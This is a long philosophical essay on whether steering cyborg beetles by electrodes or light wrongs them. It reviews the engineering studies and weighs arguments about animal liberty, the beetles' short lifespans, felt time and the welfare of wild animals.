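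Maharbiz and Sato (2010) write in *Cyborg Beetles* that "the insect flies itself". But they also wanted to be able to override whatever it was trying to do, because an insect that could ignore commands would make "a crummy robot". Their pulses worked regardless of what the beetle was doing. A beetle walking along a table took off, a flying beetle fell to the floor, and a beetle lying on its back beat its wings.

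Steering later became more precise. *Deciphering the role of a coleopteran steering muscle via free flight stimulation* (2015) reported experiments by Sato, Maharbiz and colleagues on a muscle that folds the wing. The muscle also steers the beetle, according to Science News' *Cyborg beetles reveal secrets of insect flight*. Maharbiz told Neuroscience News that their earlier control of steering had been "relatively crude".

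The original take-off command may also do more damage than first thought. The 2009 team flew the same beetles on later days and concluded that the stimulation caused little permanent harm. But in *Electrical Stimulation of Coleopteran Muscle for Initiating Flight* (Choo, Li and colleagues, 2016), all five beetles that received optic lobe stimulation lost control in the air, and none could fly for ten seconds. Beetles with covered eyes flew just as badly but recovered when their eyes were uncovered, which suggests that the procedure had damaged the stimulated beetles' vision. The sample was small, and the experiment can't show whether any damage came from the wires or the current.

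Choo and colleagues recommend stimulating the muscle that powers the downstroke of the wings instead. This started a flight in 82 of 90 trials, and none of the nine beetles lost the ability to steer. So a beetle's flight can be controlled without injuring its brain, and an objection to control itself needs some other basis than that injury.

### Driving the legs

Engineers can control much more of a beetle's movement when it walks. In *A Biological Micro Actuator*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2014) put electrodes into three opposing pairs of muscle groups in a flower beetle's front leg. They could then swing the leg forward or back, raise or lower it, and bend or straighten it. The system measured the leg's position and adjusted the signal, so the movements could be quite precise.

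Two years later, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Insect-computer hybrid legged robot with user-adjustable speed, step length and walking gait*, made whole beetles walk this way. A small computer stimulated the leg muscles in a fixed sequence. Changing the order of the signals changed the beetle's gait, for example to a gallop. Changing their duration altered its speed and step length, according to Science News' *These cyborg beetles walk the walk*.

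When a beetle walks on its own, its nervous system controls when each leg moves. Here the computer controls that timing. The beetle still moves with its own muscles and energy, but it doesn't choose its steps while the sequence runs.

### False touches and real lights

Engineers usually steer darkling beetles by stimulating their senses instead of their muscles. In 2018 Vo-Doan, Sato and colleagues showed that pulses in the antennae could make a darkling beetle turn, stop or walk backwards. The method relies on how a beetle avoids obstacles. Le and colleagues explain that when an insect's left antenna touches something, receptors in the antenna send a signal to the nervous system and the insect turns right. Pulses in the left antenna produce the same turn when nothing is there.

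The beetles turn less and less as the signal is repeated, either because they come to ignore it or because the contact between wire and tissue deteriorates. Sense organs often fire in bursts, so Le and colleagues divided each signal into four short bursts to imitate a real touch more closely. The beetles' turns became about 52% larger, and their responses faded about 30% more slowly.

Fitzgerald and colleagues put the electrodes into the elytra, the hard wing cases, and left the antennae free so that their climbing beetles could feel obstacles ahead. Pulses to the elytra excite sense organs and seem to trigger avoidance or escape, so the beetle moves forward and sideways, away from the stimulated side. An operator can use this to press the beetle against a wall. The beetle then gauges the wall with its antennae and legs and places its own feet as it climbs.

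A beetle needed about three signals to climb a low step and about ten to climb a wall. Insects usually climb an obstacle if their antennae can reach the top, but tend to walk alongside a taller one. A wall is also physically harder to climb, so the extra signals don't prove that the beetles were reluctant. Still, the number of signals may roughly measure how far the command departs from what a beetle would otherwise do.

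Some beetles can be steered without electrodes. *Light-Guided Cyborg Beetles* describes a backpack that shines a blue light to one side of a beetle from a species attracted to blue. Within seconds, the beetle turns more than 60° towards the light. The operator is exploiting this attraction, but the beetle is responding to a real light and is not injured.

### Free steps on a chosen route

In Le and colleagues' path-following trials, a computer checked the beetle's direction every 1 or 1.5 seconds. If the beetle was facing roughly the right way, the computer sent a 200-millisecond signal to speed it up. Otherwise, it sent a turning signal, which lasted 550 milliseconds including the gaps between bursts. Assuming one signal per check, the beetle was free of stimulation 45% to 87% of the time.

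Between signals, the beetle walked as it liked. Yet it strayed only about 12 millimetres from a curve set by the computer, because the next signal corrected any detour. So a beetle can make most of its own movements and still have almost no influence over where it ends up.

### Force, deception and confinement

Suppose you want to stop a man from reaching a café. You could march him off in the other direction, tell him falsely that the café has closed, or lock him in his house. Each interferes with him in a different way. If you march him off, his body no longer does what he is trying to do. If you lie, he still controls his body but acts on false information. If you lock him in, he has full control of his body and accurate information but fewer places to go.

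Driving a beetle's leg muscles is like marching the man away. False touches to the antennae or wing cases are like the lie, although a beetle may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Keeping the beetle in a box is like locking the door. The pulses to the optic lobes are harder to classify. They trigger the beetle's own flight circuits, but a beetle on its back has no reason to take off, however its surroundings seem to it. That makes the method closer to force than to deception, even though the signal goes through the brain.

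Force is often the worst of these for a person, but it's less clear that it is worse for a beetle. A false touch works because the beetle treats it as something to avoid or escape. If beetles have feelings, each false touch might be unpleasant or even frightening. A muscle contraction that the beetle did not start might feel like very little. People who have electrical muscle stimulation from a physiotherapist often find it strange but not distressing.

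The two methods may also differ in what they frustrate. If a beetle is heading left towards food and the electrodes pull it right, it fails to do what it is trying to do. If it instead feels a false touch on its left, it may stop trying to go left. The man who hears that the café has closed goes home willingly and may never feel thwarted, but he doesn't get his coffee. A deceived beetle might likewise lose something it wanted without feeling frustrated. That still counts against deceiving it if unmet desires matter even when they cause no frustration.

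### Does a beetle have any agency to lose?

Maharbiz and Sato wrote that working on insects let them postpone ethical questions about free will that would be more pressing with vertebrates.

In 2025 the philosopher Kristin Andrews objected that cyborg control takes away all of an animal's agency, its ability to act for itself. Nicole Xu, an engineer who has fitted jellyfish with electronics that control their swimming, disagrees, but she is speaking of jellyfish. Unlike beetles, jellyfish have no central brain, so even if she is right about them, we can't assume the same of beetles.

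Andrews's charge is most plausible for the beetles whose legs a computer drives in sequence. It's too strong for a climbing beetle, which assesses the wall and places its own feet. But Xu's side has a weakness too. Someone who points to everything a steered animal still does can easily overlook that it no longer controls its route.

A defender of remote control might reply that a beetle has no agency. If it only reacts to what it touches, sees and smells, then an operator who adds another touch is replacing one external cause with another, and takes no control away from the beetle.

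Experiments on fruit flies make it hard to believe that insects only react to their surroundings. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, attached flies to a device that recorded their attempts to turn and surrounded them with plain white walls, so that nothing they saw changed. If their turns were only reactions, the flies should have stopped turning, or turned at random because of noise in their nervous systems.

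The flies kept trying to turn. Their turns came in clusters separated by longer pauses, with a similar pattern over short and long periods, and standard models of random behaviour could not reproduce this timing. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain generates some of its behaviour without any outside prompt.

Björn Brembs, who took part in that study, developed the idea in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2011). An animal that always responds to a situation in the same way is easy for predators to exploit, so evolution should favour animals that can vary what they do. Brembs thinks this ability comes in degrees and that even simple animals have some of it. He doesn't claim that a fly escapes the laws of physics or reflects on its choices. Something can also generate its own behaviour without feeling anything.

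These were flies, so we can't assume the results hold for beetles. The engineering papers contain only hints of the same thing. When Sato and his colleagues hung a small beetle from a string and paused the signals, it zigzagged in no obvious pattern, but they weren't keeping its surroundings constant. The mealworms that gave up on the apple branch are better evidence that a beetle can act to get something. Together, the findings make it reasonable to think that an operator interferes with activity that comes from the beetle, but they don't show that the beetle is worse off for it.

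### The case against an interest in liberty

In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (Cochrane, 2009), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals are not worse off merely because they are unfree. He defines an interest as something that makes life go better or worse for the individual, then asks whether liberty does this in itself or only by leading to other good things, such as pleasure or relief from pain.

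Cochrane thinks that liberty matters in itself for most humans. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life, with friends and a loving wife, but he doesn't know that they are actors and that a television company controls his world. Most of us think his life is going badly for him in an important way, although he is happy. Cochrane also imagines a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting only to serve her master. She gets what she wants, but it would still be better for her to be free.

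Cochrane's explanation is that Truman and the slave are autonomous. They can form an idea of a good life, revise it and live by it, and other people have taken that away from them. Autonomy requires the ability to think about one's own desires, and there is little evidence that most animals have it. He makes a possible exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which he would protect as a precaution.

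He compares breeding and training a horse for show-jumping with breeding and training a child for gymnastics. The child loses the chance to choose a different life even if the training is kind. The horse has no life plan for anyone to override. A trainer who beats the horse or keeps it in a bad stable harms it by making it suffer. On this view, calling a beetle a slave is a mistake even if the beetle can feel, because slavery wrongs people partly by overriding their plans, and a beetle can't make plans.

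Cochrane considers two objections to this. One is Tom Regan's point that animals have preferences and act to satisfy them, even if they never reflect on them. Cochrane replies that satisfying a desire isn't always good for an animal, as when an overweight dog wants more food. More importantly, an animal can pursue its desires without being free. A well-treated pet dog can still seek food, company and exercise while its owner controls much of its life.

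The other argument is that an animal lives well by doing what its species naturally does. Cochrane replies that this confuses being a good example of a species with having a good life. A stag that fights for territory is behaving as stags do, but if he loses and is badly wounded, the fight has hardly been good for him. So the fact that wild beetles go where they like doesn't by itself show that steering a beetle harms it.

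Cochrane's argument is about vertebrates because he thought insects were probably not conscious, a common view in 2009. The evidence on insects has improved since then, but if beetles feel, his argument seems to apply to them at least as well as to horses. Although a mealworm changes its goal when apple becomes unpleasant, this is much simpler than revising an idea of a good life.

Cochrane's most important answer to Regan can be used to defend keeping a beetle, but not steering one by remote control. A pet dog can pursue what it wants because its owner doesn't decide every turn it takes, and a captive beetle can likewise walk over to a piece of carrot. But a beetle can't reach a carrot on its left if an operator's signals keep sending it right.

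Cochrane accepts that liberty matters to animals as a means, though he could still deny that pursuing a desire is good in itself. He also accepts that an animal's interest in liberty can be strong when losing it causes suffering or frustration. So even on his view, steering a beetle can set back its interests. Anyone defending the practice has to show that the beetle doesn't mind being steered, and can't do that by pointing out that it has no life plan.

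### Why freedom might matter to an animal anyway

In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (2015), Andreas Schmidt accepts, for the sake of argument, that freedom is only a means to other things for animals. But he denies that we can therefore ignore it and simply provide those other things, because we would have to know what they were.

He gives three reasons for leaving an animal with options. Its needs change over time, as a piglet's differ from a grown pig's. We often don't know what it wants, and we can't ask. And control over its surroundings can itself protect it from harm. In a 1967 experiment, dogs that could stop a series of electric shocks recovered quickly, while dogs that received the same shocks with no control over them later showed signs of helplessness.

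For beetles, the strongest of these reasons seems to be our ignorance of what they want. Most people can tell when a dog wants to go out, but hardly anyone can tell whether a darkling beetle would prefer to be somewhere else, so letting it choose is one of the few ways to find out. Changing needs probably matter less for an adult that lives about three months, although it still has to feed, rest and mate at different times.

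The argument about control is harder to apply. It would be a serious concern if repeated signals made beetles helpless, as the shocks did to the dogs. But, as the detached cockroach leg suggests, helpless behaviour alone wouldn't show that a beetle was suffering. Schmidt adds that animals may find restrictions more stressful than we do because they can't understand the reason for them. A patient knows why she has to lie still in a scanner, but if a beetle finds the signals unpleasant, it can't take comfort in knowing that they may help people trapped under rubble.

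Schmidt argues for a presumption in favour of freedom, which other considerations can outweigh. He thinks it applies mainly to general practices and less to single occasions. We may know that one beetle loses nothing by being steered across a table for two minutes, but we know much less about what thousands of beetles lose if engineers keep and steer them routinely. That seems right, and it makes the presumption more relevant to a search-and-rescue programme than to a single demonstration.

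Giroux (2016) argues in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, and that a right to be free should protect this interest. She rejects Cochrane's emphasis on governing one's own life. Liberty can instead mean that nobody interferes with you (negative liberty) or that nobody has the power to interfere with you as they please (republican liberty).

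The republican idea of freedom comes from thinking about slaves with kind masters. A master who never gives an order still could, so the slave is not free. By the same reasoning, a beetle with a backpack is unfree even while the backpack is switched off. Schmidt asks why an animal should care about a power that nobody uses. This is a good question for beetles, because a slave knows that the master could change his mind and has to live accordingly, while a beetle does not know there is an operator.

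Negative liberty is more promising, because interference changes what happens to the beetle. But it is hard to decide how much agency an animal needs before interference violates its liberty. A seedling grows towards a lamp, and nobody thinks a gardener violates its liberty by moving the lamp. A beetle that turns towards a blue light may be doing something only slightly more complicated. A mealworm that avoids a branch because of what it has learned elsewhere is doing a good deal more. If this kind of agency is enough, beetles have a reasonable case for inclusion, but it rests on a handful of experiments with larvae and other insects.

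Heather Browning and Walter Veit try to make the dispute depend less on intuition in *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (2021). Writing mainly about zoos, they separate the claim that freedom is good for animals in itself from the claim that it helps them get other things they need. They argue that we should compare the welfare of captive and wild animals before deciding how much freedom matters to animals.

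Researchers could run a similar test for remote control by giving a fitted beetle two identical shelters and sending the turning signal only when it was in one of them. If the beetle came to avoid that shelter, we would have some evidence that the signal was unpleasant. Researchers could then compare false touches with direct muscle stimulation, and both with the blue light. The results would help us assess Cochrane's and Schmidt's arguments, which both depend on what control does to the animal, though they wouldn't prove that beetles feel or show whether freedom is good in itself.

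### Which kinds of control matter

The table assumes that beetles feel. It shows when each kind of control would set back a beetle's interests, according to Cochrane, Schmidt and Giroux.

| Kind of control | Cochrane | Schmidt | Giroux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving muscles | Only if it hurts or frustrates the beetle, which is likely when the beetle is trying to do something else | Presumably yes, since the beetle can do little to change what happens | Yes, if beetles have enough agency |
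| False touch signals | Only if the signal is unpleasant or keeps the beetle from something it wants | Presumably yes, since we don't know what the beetle would have chosen | Yes, if beetles have enough agency |
| Attracting it with a light | Rarely, unless it keeps the beetle from food or rest | Perhaps slightly, since the beetle can still go elsewhere | Doubtful as interference, but the operator still has power over it |
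| Confinement | Only if the beetle suffers or is frustrated | Presumably yes, especially in a small, bare box | Yes, if beetles have enough agency |

Cochrane seems right that a beetle lacks the kind of interest in freedom that makes slavery so terrible for a person. Schmidt is also right that this doesn't entitle us to disregard freedom, particularly with an animal we understand so poorly. If a beetle can feel, it probably has a modest interest in being able to go after what it wants. Steering the beetle may set back that interest even without causing pain, though a beetle that isn't heading anywhere in particular may lose nothing by being made to turn.

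If freedom is the concern, keeping a beetle in a box deserves as much attention as steering it. Each of Le and colleagues' beetles went through 12 trials of up to five minutes, so the computer steered it for an hour at most. It spent most of the rest of its three months in captivity. Anyone who objects that the hour of steering restricts the beetle's freedom needs to explain why the roughly two thousand other hours don't matter more. Part of the answer may be that a beetle in a box can still walk over to the carrot when it is hungry.

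## Whether a short life weakens the claim

The lifespan argument is that a beetle lives too briefly for any interest it has in freedom to matter. Some people who make this argument think that an animal with so little time would gain nothing from pain and so probably doesn't feel any. Others accept that it may feel pain but think it has little to lose. The boldest version is that nobody owes anything to a creature that will be dead in a few months anyway. All three versions assume that beetles live short lives, so that should be checked first.

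### How long the beetles live

Vice's figure of three to six months for flower beetles is close to what others report. R&D World's *Remote-controlled Cyborg Beetle Flies, Turns and Hovers* (2015) gives adults five to six months. Neither article cites any data, but a hobbyist who breeds the beetles writes in *Beetles as Pets* (2013) that adults normally live three to five months.

These figures of three to six months cover only adulthood and leave out most of the animal's life. The same breeder's larvae take roughly six to eight months to grow, and another breeder's page, *genus: Mecynorhina*, adds about three months in the cocoon. A flower beetle is therefore nine to eleven months old when it emerges as an adult and an engineer can put a backpack on it.

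Fitzgerald and colleagues call the darkling beetle's three months a "long lifespan" and mention it among the features that make the species suitable for their work.

It is harder to find out how long beetles live after an engineer fits them with electronics. R&D World reports that the backpack is harmless and that the beetle lives out its normal adult life. Maharbiz and Sato wrote in 2010 that in their earlier work on a smaller species, the Texas June beetle, those with implants lived as long as other beetles, "a few months", and flew, ate and mated normally, but the passage gives no numbers. Choo and colleagues reported that all the flower beetles that received muscle stimulation survived for more than seven days. That is reassuring about the operation, but a week is much less than several months.

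Kai, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains*, put a whole controller and its battery inside the abdomens of Madagascar hissing cockroaches. Four of the first seven died within a week, but six of the next seven lived for more than 50 days. This surgery is much more invasive than running a few wires into a beetle, so the early deaths are weak evidence about beetles. But the difference between the two groups shows that one group's survival rate can be a poor guide to another's, even in the same laboratory. A beetle carefully fitted with wires plausibly lives about as long as any other, but there is little published evidence for this.

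Insects are generally not as short-lived as people tend to think. Barrett, an insect physiologist, says in *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs* (Rodriguez, Harris and Moore, 2024) that nearly everybody assumes insects produce huge numbers of young, ignore them and soon die. Many do, and some adult mayflies live for only five minutes. But queen ants can live for up to 30 years, a termite king and queen can stay together for 20, and some cicadas spend about 17 years as juveniles. One fly raises its larvae one at a time inside its body and has only four or five in its life.

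So the lifespan argument may apply to the beetles that engineers steer, but it can't be a general defence of controlling insects.

### Would pain be any use in a short life?

Gibbons and colleagues mention short lifespans as one reason people have historically left insects out of debates about animal welfare. The evolutionary argument is that pain presumably takes neurons and energy to produce, and helps an animal by teaching it what to avoid and making it rest an injury. An animal that lives only a few weeks has less time to benefit.

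The value of learning depends on how often the animal can use what it learns, and an insect may get many chances in a single day. The bumblebees that chose between hot and cool feeders took a few trips to learn which to visit, and the mealworms learned the way to the apple in a day. A lesson that helps within hours is worth learning even if the insect dies next month. A short adult life can also make an injury more harmful. If a beetle has only a few weeks to find a mate, three days of limping could greatly reduce its chance of reproducing.

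Barrett makes a similar point about how strong an insect's pain might be. She asks what use a very small pain would be if pain exists to drive an animal away from serious threats. She concludes that we can't infer small pains from small bodies, and the same reasoning applies to short lives. This argument doesn't show that insects feel pain, since natural selection might have given them an equally powerful drive that they don't feel.

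Barrett also describes naked mole-rats, which have lost one kind of pain. They live crowded together in burrows where carbon dioxide builds up and makes their tissues acidic. This would presumably hurt all the time, but they have evolved a way to block the signal. They still feel heat and pressure. If a short life made some kinds of pain useless, such as an ache that keeps an animal resting for months, we might expect insects to have lost those kinds and kept the rest.

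The argument is most persuasive for the adult mayfly, which has almost no time to learn anything. It is much weaker for a flower beetle, which lives about a year in total. Some vertebrates also have very short lives. Labord's chameleon, from Madagascar, lives only four or five months after hatching, and it would be rash to conclude from this that it feels no pain. Lifespan may be some evidence when we know nothing else about an animal, but evidence from nerves and behaviour is much more informative.

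### What a beetle loses by dying early

The idea that a beetle has less to lose is more promising. According to the deprivation account, the most common philosophical account of why death is bad, death harms the one who dies by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Killing a flower beetle at the start of its adult life deprives it of six months at most, while killing a ten-year-old girl deprives her of about seventy years. Even if the beetle's days were as good as the girl's, her loss would be about 140 times as large. If the beetle's life is so hard that its remaining days would have been bad, death may not deprive it of anything good.

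The philosopher Jeff McMahan adds a second reason to think that a beetle loses little by dying. The deprivation account seems to imply that death is worse for a newborn baby than for a woman of twenty, because the baby loses more years. Many people find this hard to believe, and in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) McMahan explains why it might be false. An individual's present stake in a future good, which he calls its time-relative interest, depends on the value of that good and on how closely the individual is connected to the future self who would enjoy it. Memories, plans and a continuing character strengthen this connection. The woman is closely connected to her future self, while the baby has hardly any connection to its own.

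A beetle's connections to its future also seem weak. It can remember some of what it has learned, but nothing suggests that it plans for next week. So on McMahan's view, a beetle has only a weak interest in staying alive, but this weakness comes from the kind of mind it has. A beetle with the same mind and an eighty-year lifespan would have more future to lose but would be just as weakly connected to it.

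Both accounts are about death, but a steered beetle that lives out its normal life loses none of it. It may lose the chance to do what it wants with some of its time. McMahan's discount doesn't reduce that loss, because it applies to an animal's present interest in its future, not to its interest in something it wants now, such as reaching a carrot.

The same is true of control planned for later. McMahan thinks injuring a foetus can be seriously wrong, even if the foetus has little interest in its own future, because the injury will affect the person it becomes. Similarly, a beetle on Monday may have almost no stake in what happens to it on Friday, but the operator who controls it on Friday will set back the interests it has then.

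A short life limits how long any one beetle can be controlled, but it needn't reduce the total amount of control, because engineers can replace beetles that die. A rescue service that kept one flower beetle ready for duty at all times for ten years would need at least 20 in succession, or about 40 if each lived only 90 days as an adult. Each beetle would lose less than a tortoise that did the same job for all ten years, but the total time in service would be the same.

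### Fourteen days of control

Suppose that an engineer controls a beetle for 14 days. This is far longer than the hour or less of steering in Le and colleagues' trials, but it makes the arithmetic clear. The calculation is:

share of life = days under control ÷ days in the life

| Lifespan used for comparison | Share taken up by 14 days | Same share of an 80-year human life |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days as an adult | 8% | 6 years |
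| 90 days as an adult | 16% | 12 years |
| A flower beetle's whole life of 12 to 16 months | 3% to 4% | 2 to 3 years |

A critic could therefore say that 14 days of control is like taking 6 to 12 years from a person. The bottom row shows how much this depends on counting only adult life. One could also count only the time the beetle has left. Le and colleagues used beetles that were one to two months old, to minimize the effect of old age on the results. With a three-month lifespan, such a beetle has 30 to 60 days left, and 14 days would be 23% to 47% of that time.

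The arithmetic is right, but for pain, share of life seems to be the wrong measure. Suppose a woman had toothache all last week, and today her doctor tells her that she will probably live to 100 instead of 80. The toothache now takes up a smaller share of her life, but it was just as bad. In the same way, we shouldn't count a beetle's week of pain as several years just because the beetle dies young.

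The share of a life that is lost is a more useful measure when the things that make a life good take time or have to happen at a particular stage. Someone who spends the years from 20 to 32 in prison may lose the chance to train for a career or have children. If people lived for a thousand years and stayed young for most of them, the same sentence would still be terrible, but it would leave time for both afterwards. Taking 12 years from a person is so serious partly because so many of our plans depend on those years.

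As far as anyone knows, a beetle has no plans for the 14 days to interrupt, so it isn't in the same position as someone serving a 12-year sentence. But its life does have stages, and an adult has a few months to mate. If it enjoys mating, losing 14 days at the wrong time could deprive it of something it can't make up later. It might lose almost nothing if it would otherwise have spent those days alone in a box. It is therefore better to ask what the beetle would have done with the time than to rely on the percentage of its life that was taken.

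The percentages can also make a short period of control sound worse than it is. One hour of a 90-day life is the same share as about 13 days of an 80-year life. Taking 13 days from a person would be a real imposition, but nobody would compare it to a life of slavery.

A short life does not make a given period of control less serious, whether the period is measured in days or as a share of the animal's life. Fourteen days is the same length of time for a beetle as for a tortoise, and a much larger share of the beetle's life. A short lifespan helps the defender only when the beetle's death ends the control earlier than it would otherwise have ended.

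### Does time feel longer to an insect?

If small, fast animals experience more in a day than we do, 90 days could be a longer life for a beetle than it sounds to us.

The usual evidence that time feels longer to some insects than to us comes from flickering lights. A lamp that flashes fast enough seems to glow steadily. The rate at which this happens, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, is about 60 flashes a second for humans. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) gives a range of 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If felt time increased in proportion to this frequency, 14 days would feel to such an insect like 47 to 82 days, and 90 days would feel like 300 to 525.

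These figures are for other insects, and beetles may differ. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared 34 species and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to see faster flicker, as do animals that live in bright light. All 34 species were vertebrates, so the pattern may not hold for beetles, even small ones that live in bright light. The one beetle Healy and colleagues mention, a tiger beetle, is an example of slow vision. When it chases prey, it has to keep stopping to work out where the prey has gone.

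Seeing fast flicker is also different from feeling that time passes slowly. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* points out that our own flicker threshold falls in dim light, but events don't seem to speed up when we walk into a dark room. Haarlem found that thresholds differ substantially among healthy people. It would be odd to conclude from this that a week feels longer to some of them than to others.

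Jason Schukraft, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, estimates a 40% chance that flicker thresholds roughly track felt time under ideal conditions. He thinks any link probably holds only for animals that live in fairly bright places, rely heavily on sight and behave flexibly. A darkling beetle feeling its way up a wall with its antennae doesn't seem a good candidate. Schukraft also warns that an animal with twice our threshold might not experience twice as much time, so the calculation above could be badly wrong even for a bee.

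Another question is whether felt time matters. *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a companion report from Rethink Priorities, suggests that a honeybee's pain probably involves more suffering per minute than similar pain in an animal for which time passes more quickly. Mogensen disagrees, pointing out that someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. So if felt time matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, and he examines two theories of what that could be.

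One theory is that time seems to slow down, as people often report after a car accident, because our thoughts speed up compared with events around us. Mogensen replies that faster thoughts alongside a pain don't in themselves make it worse. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that some animals have more frames per second. But dividing a minute of pain into more frames doesn't obviously add any pain. It might if the extra frames filled moments of unconsciousness between the others, but then the animal would be in pain for more of the minute, so clock time would still be what mattered.

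Mogensen admits that he can't rule out a better theory on which felt time does matter. Until someone has such a theory and can apply it to beetles, it seems best to measure both a beetle's life and its pain by the clock. Anyone who prefers felt time should use it for both. A defender who says that a beetle's life feels short has some reason to think that its bad hours feel short too.

### Does a short life cancel what others owe?

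Controlling a being can wrong it even when it has little life left to lose, which the boldest version of the lifespan argument has to deny. Suppose a company attaches electrodes to the arms of a sleeping hospital patient who has two weeks to live, and uses her to demonstrate a device that makes people's muscles move. She feels nothing, never finds out and dies no sooner as a result. The company has clearly wronged her, and the fact that she had only two weeks left is no defence.

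The premise also fails when applied to slavery. A man with three months to live has as much right to be free for those months as anyone else has, even though a slaveholder might pay less for him because he would get less work out of him.

A defender may point out that both of these people, unlike a beetle, have decades of life behind them and can object to what others do to them. A baby with an illness that will kill it within three months of birth has no such history and can't refuse anything either. Its whole life will be no longer than a darkling beetle's adult life, and it will never make a plan. If a laboratory moved the baby's arms and legs by remote control to test equipment, nearly everyone would think the laboratory had wronged the baby, even if the baby was warm, fed and free of pain.

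The Borg, the conquering cyborgs of *Star Trek*, could argue that humans die too soon to be wronged by being controlled. Cyborgs that lived for 13,000 to 26,000 years would outlive us by the same factor as we outlive an adult flower beetle. If a life is short only by comparison with the life of whoever is in control, the Borg's argument about humans is as good as our argument about beetles.

The defender could reply that eighty years is long enough, however long anyone else lives, but it is hard to find a sensible limit. A limit low enough to protect laboratory mice, which live for about two years, would also protect a queen ant that lives for thirty, and one high enough to exclude the queen ant would also exclude dogs. Hardly anyone believes that a queen ant has a stronger claim to freedom than a dog because she may live twice as long.

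The defender's best reply is that the patient, the enslaved man and the baby are all human, and that humans have a moral standing that beetles lack. Some theories of moral status support this, including Carruthers's, which gives babies the same basic standing as adults for reasons that don't extend to insects. If he is right, examples about humans can't show that anyone wrongs a beetle.

This is a serious reply, but it makes the beetle's lifespan irrelevant. If beetles lack the standing to be wronged, then a beetle that lived for eighty years but was otherwise exactly like the ones in the laboratory would lack it too, and an operator could steer it for decades without wronging it. If beetles do have that standing, we would need a reason to think that a short life removes it, and the human cases suggest that it doesn't.

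A defender could argue more moderately that beetles have weak claims, as Kagan's view allows, and that a weak claim is easy to override when the loss is small enough. Lifespan could then matter, because a beetle that is killed usually loses less time than a longer-lived animal with a similar mind. But the defender would be conceding that people owe the beetle something. A short lifespan also does little to justify control that ends well before the beetle would have died. If an operator sends a beetle under a collapsed building for an hour and it comes back unharmed, it has lost an hour of freedom, whether it would have lived for three months or thirty years.

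## Whether a safer, better-fed life makes up for control

Even if beetles have claims, defenders of steering them can reply that the beetles gain more than they lose. A steered beetle gets sugar jelly, warmth and a box that protects it from birds. According to this provision argument, it lives better than it would have in the wild, and nobody wrongs an animal by improving its life.

Whether a life is better depends on what it is compared with, and people arguing about kept beetles could have at least four comparisons in mind.

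1. The beetle's own life in the wild, if somebody caught it there.
2. Never having existed, if somebody bred it in order to steer it.
3. Life in the same box, with the same food and no steering.
4. Being left alone after a rescue, if somebody saved it from danger and then decided to use it.

Suppose an engineer finds a flower beetle struggling in a swimming pool, scoops it out and fits it with a backpack. The beetle is much better off than if it had drowned, but the engineer could also have put it down on the grass. Similarly, if a ship's captain pulls a drowning man out of the sea and makes him scrub the decks for a month, the man is better off than if the ship had never passed. He can still complain about the month, because once he was on board, the captain could have let him be.

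So the right baseline depends on the question. To find out whether meeting people was good for the beetle overall, we should compare its life with what would have happened otherwise. Whether steering harms the beetle depends instead on what else the operator could have done with it at that point. Defenders usually answer the first question and treat that as an answer to the second.

### How hard life in the wild is

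In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that most wild animals capable of feeling probably suffer more than they enjoy. Many species have far more young than can survive. Ng reports that a female fruit fly lays about 100 eggs and a housefly 75 to 200. If the population stays the same size, nearly all of these offspring must die before they breed, and Ng found it hard to imagine that such a life could be good on balance. But he thought that an animal that avoids starvation and gets to mate probably has a good life.

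Ng also argued on theoretical grounds that total suffering would exceed total enjoyment. Feelings presumably use energy, and they are useful because success feels good and failure feels bad. Natural selection should therefore favour the biggest gap between the two for a given amount of energy. If there are many failures for each success, strong suffering takes a lot of energy overall, because every animal that fails has to be able to produce it. Selection should then make each failure hurt less and each success feel better, but Ng thought this would only partly offset the larger number of failures.

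Twenty-four years later he helped to correct the mistake. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the result depends on how quickly extra spending on a feeling stops paying off. Suppose the strength of a feeling equals its cost raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, so that doubling the cost never quite doubles the feeling. If there are *n* failures for each success, the model gives:

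enjoyment of one success ÷ suffering of one failure = n^(a/(1 − a))

The table works this out for 99 failures per success. Groff and Ng use the power of 3/4 as their counterexample.

| Power *a* | Enjoyment of one success compared with suffering of one failure | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | About 10 times | Suffering is about 10 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 99 times | Equal |
| 3/4 | About 970,000 times | Enjoyment is about 9,800 times suffering |

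Nobody knows the true power, or whether the curve has this shape. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives little reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment in nature, or the reverse.

Other writers have tried to add up the suffering directly. In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, Horta (2010) uses the cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million fish lay two million eggs each and that each egg has a 10% chance of becoming a young fish. He also assumes a 10% chance that young fish are sentient, and that each one suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. That still comes to 200 billion seconds of suffering, or more than 6,000 years, each time the cod spawn.

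Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, reply that this leaves out the survivors. The same assumptions give about 2.3 days of suffering for one female's eggs, while her two surviving offspring live for 16 years each. Even if the suffering is as bad as possible and the survivors' lives are barely good, at 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 100, the good outweighs the bad. Browning and Veit say it is more than eight times as great, but their figures give about five times, which still supports their conclusion.

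Browning and Veit also think that people exaggerate how bad wild lives are. Predators usually kill quickly, since slow ones lose their prey, and fear can dull pain, as it does in rats that have met a cat. An animal that hides from predators may be cautious without being constantly afraid. Hunger feels bad, but it usually comes with the pleasure of eating. They add the pleasures of exploring, courtship and mating, and suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good.

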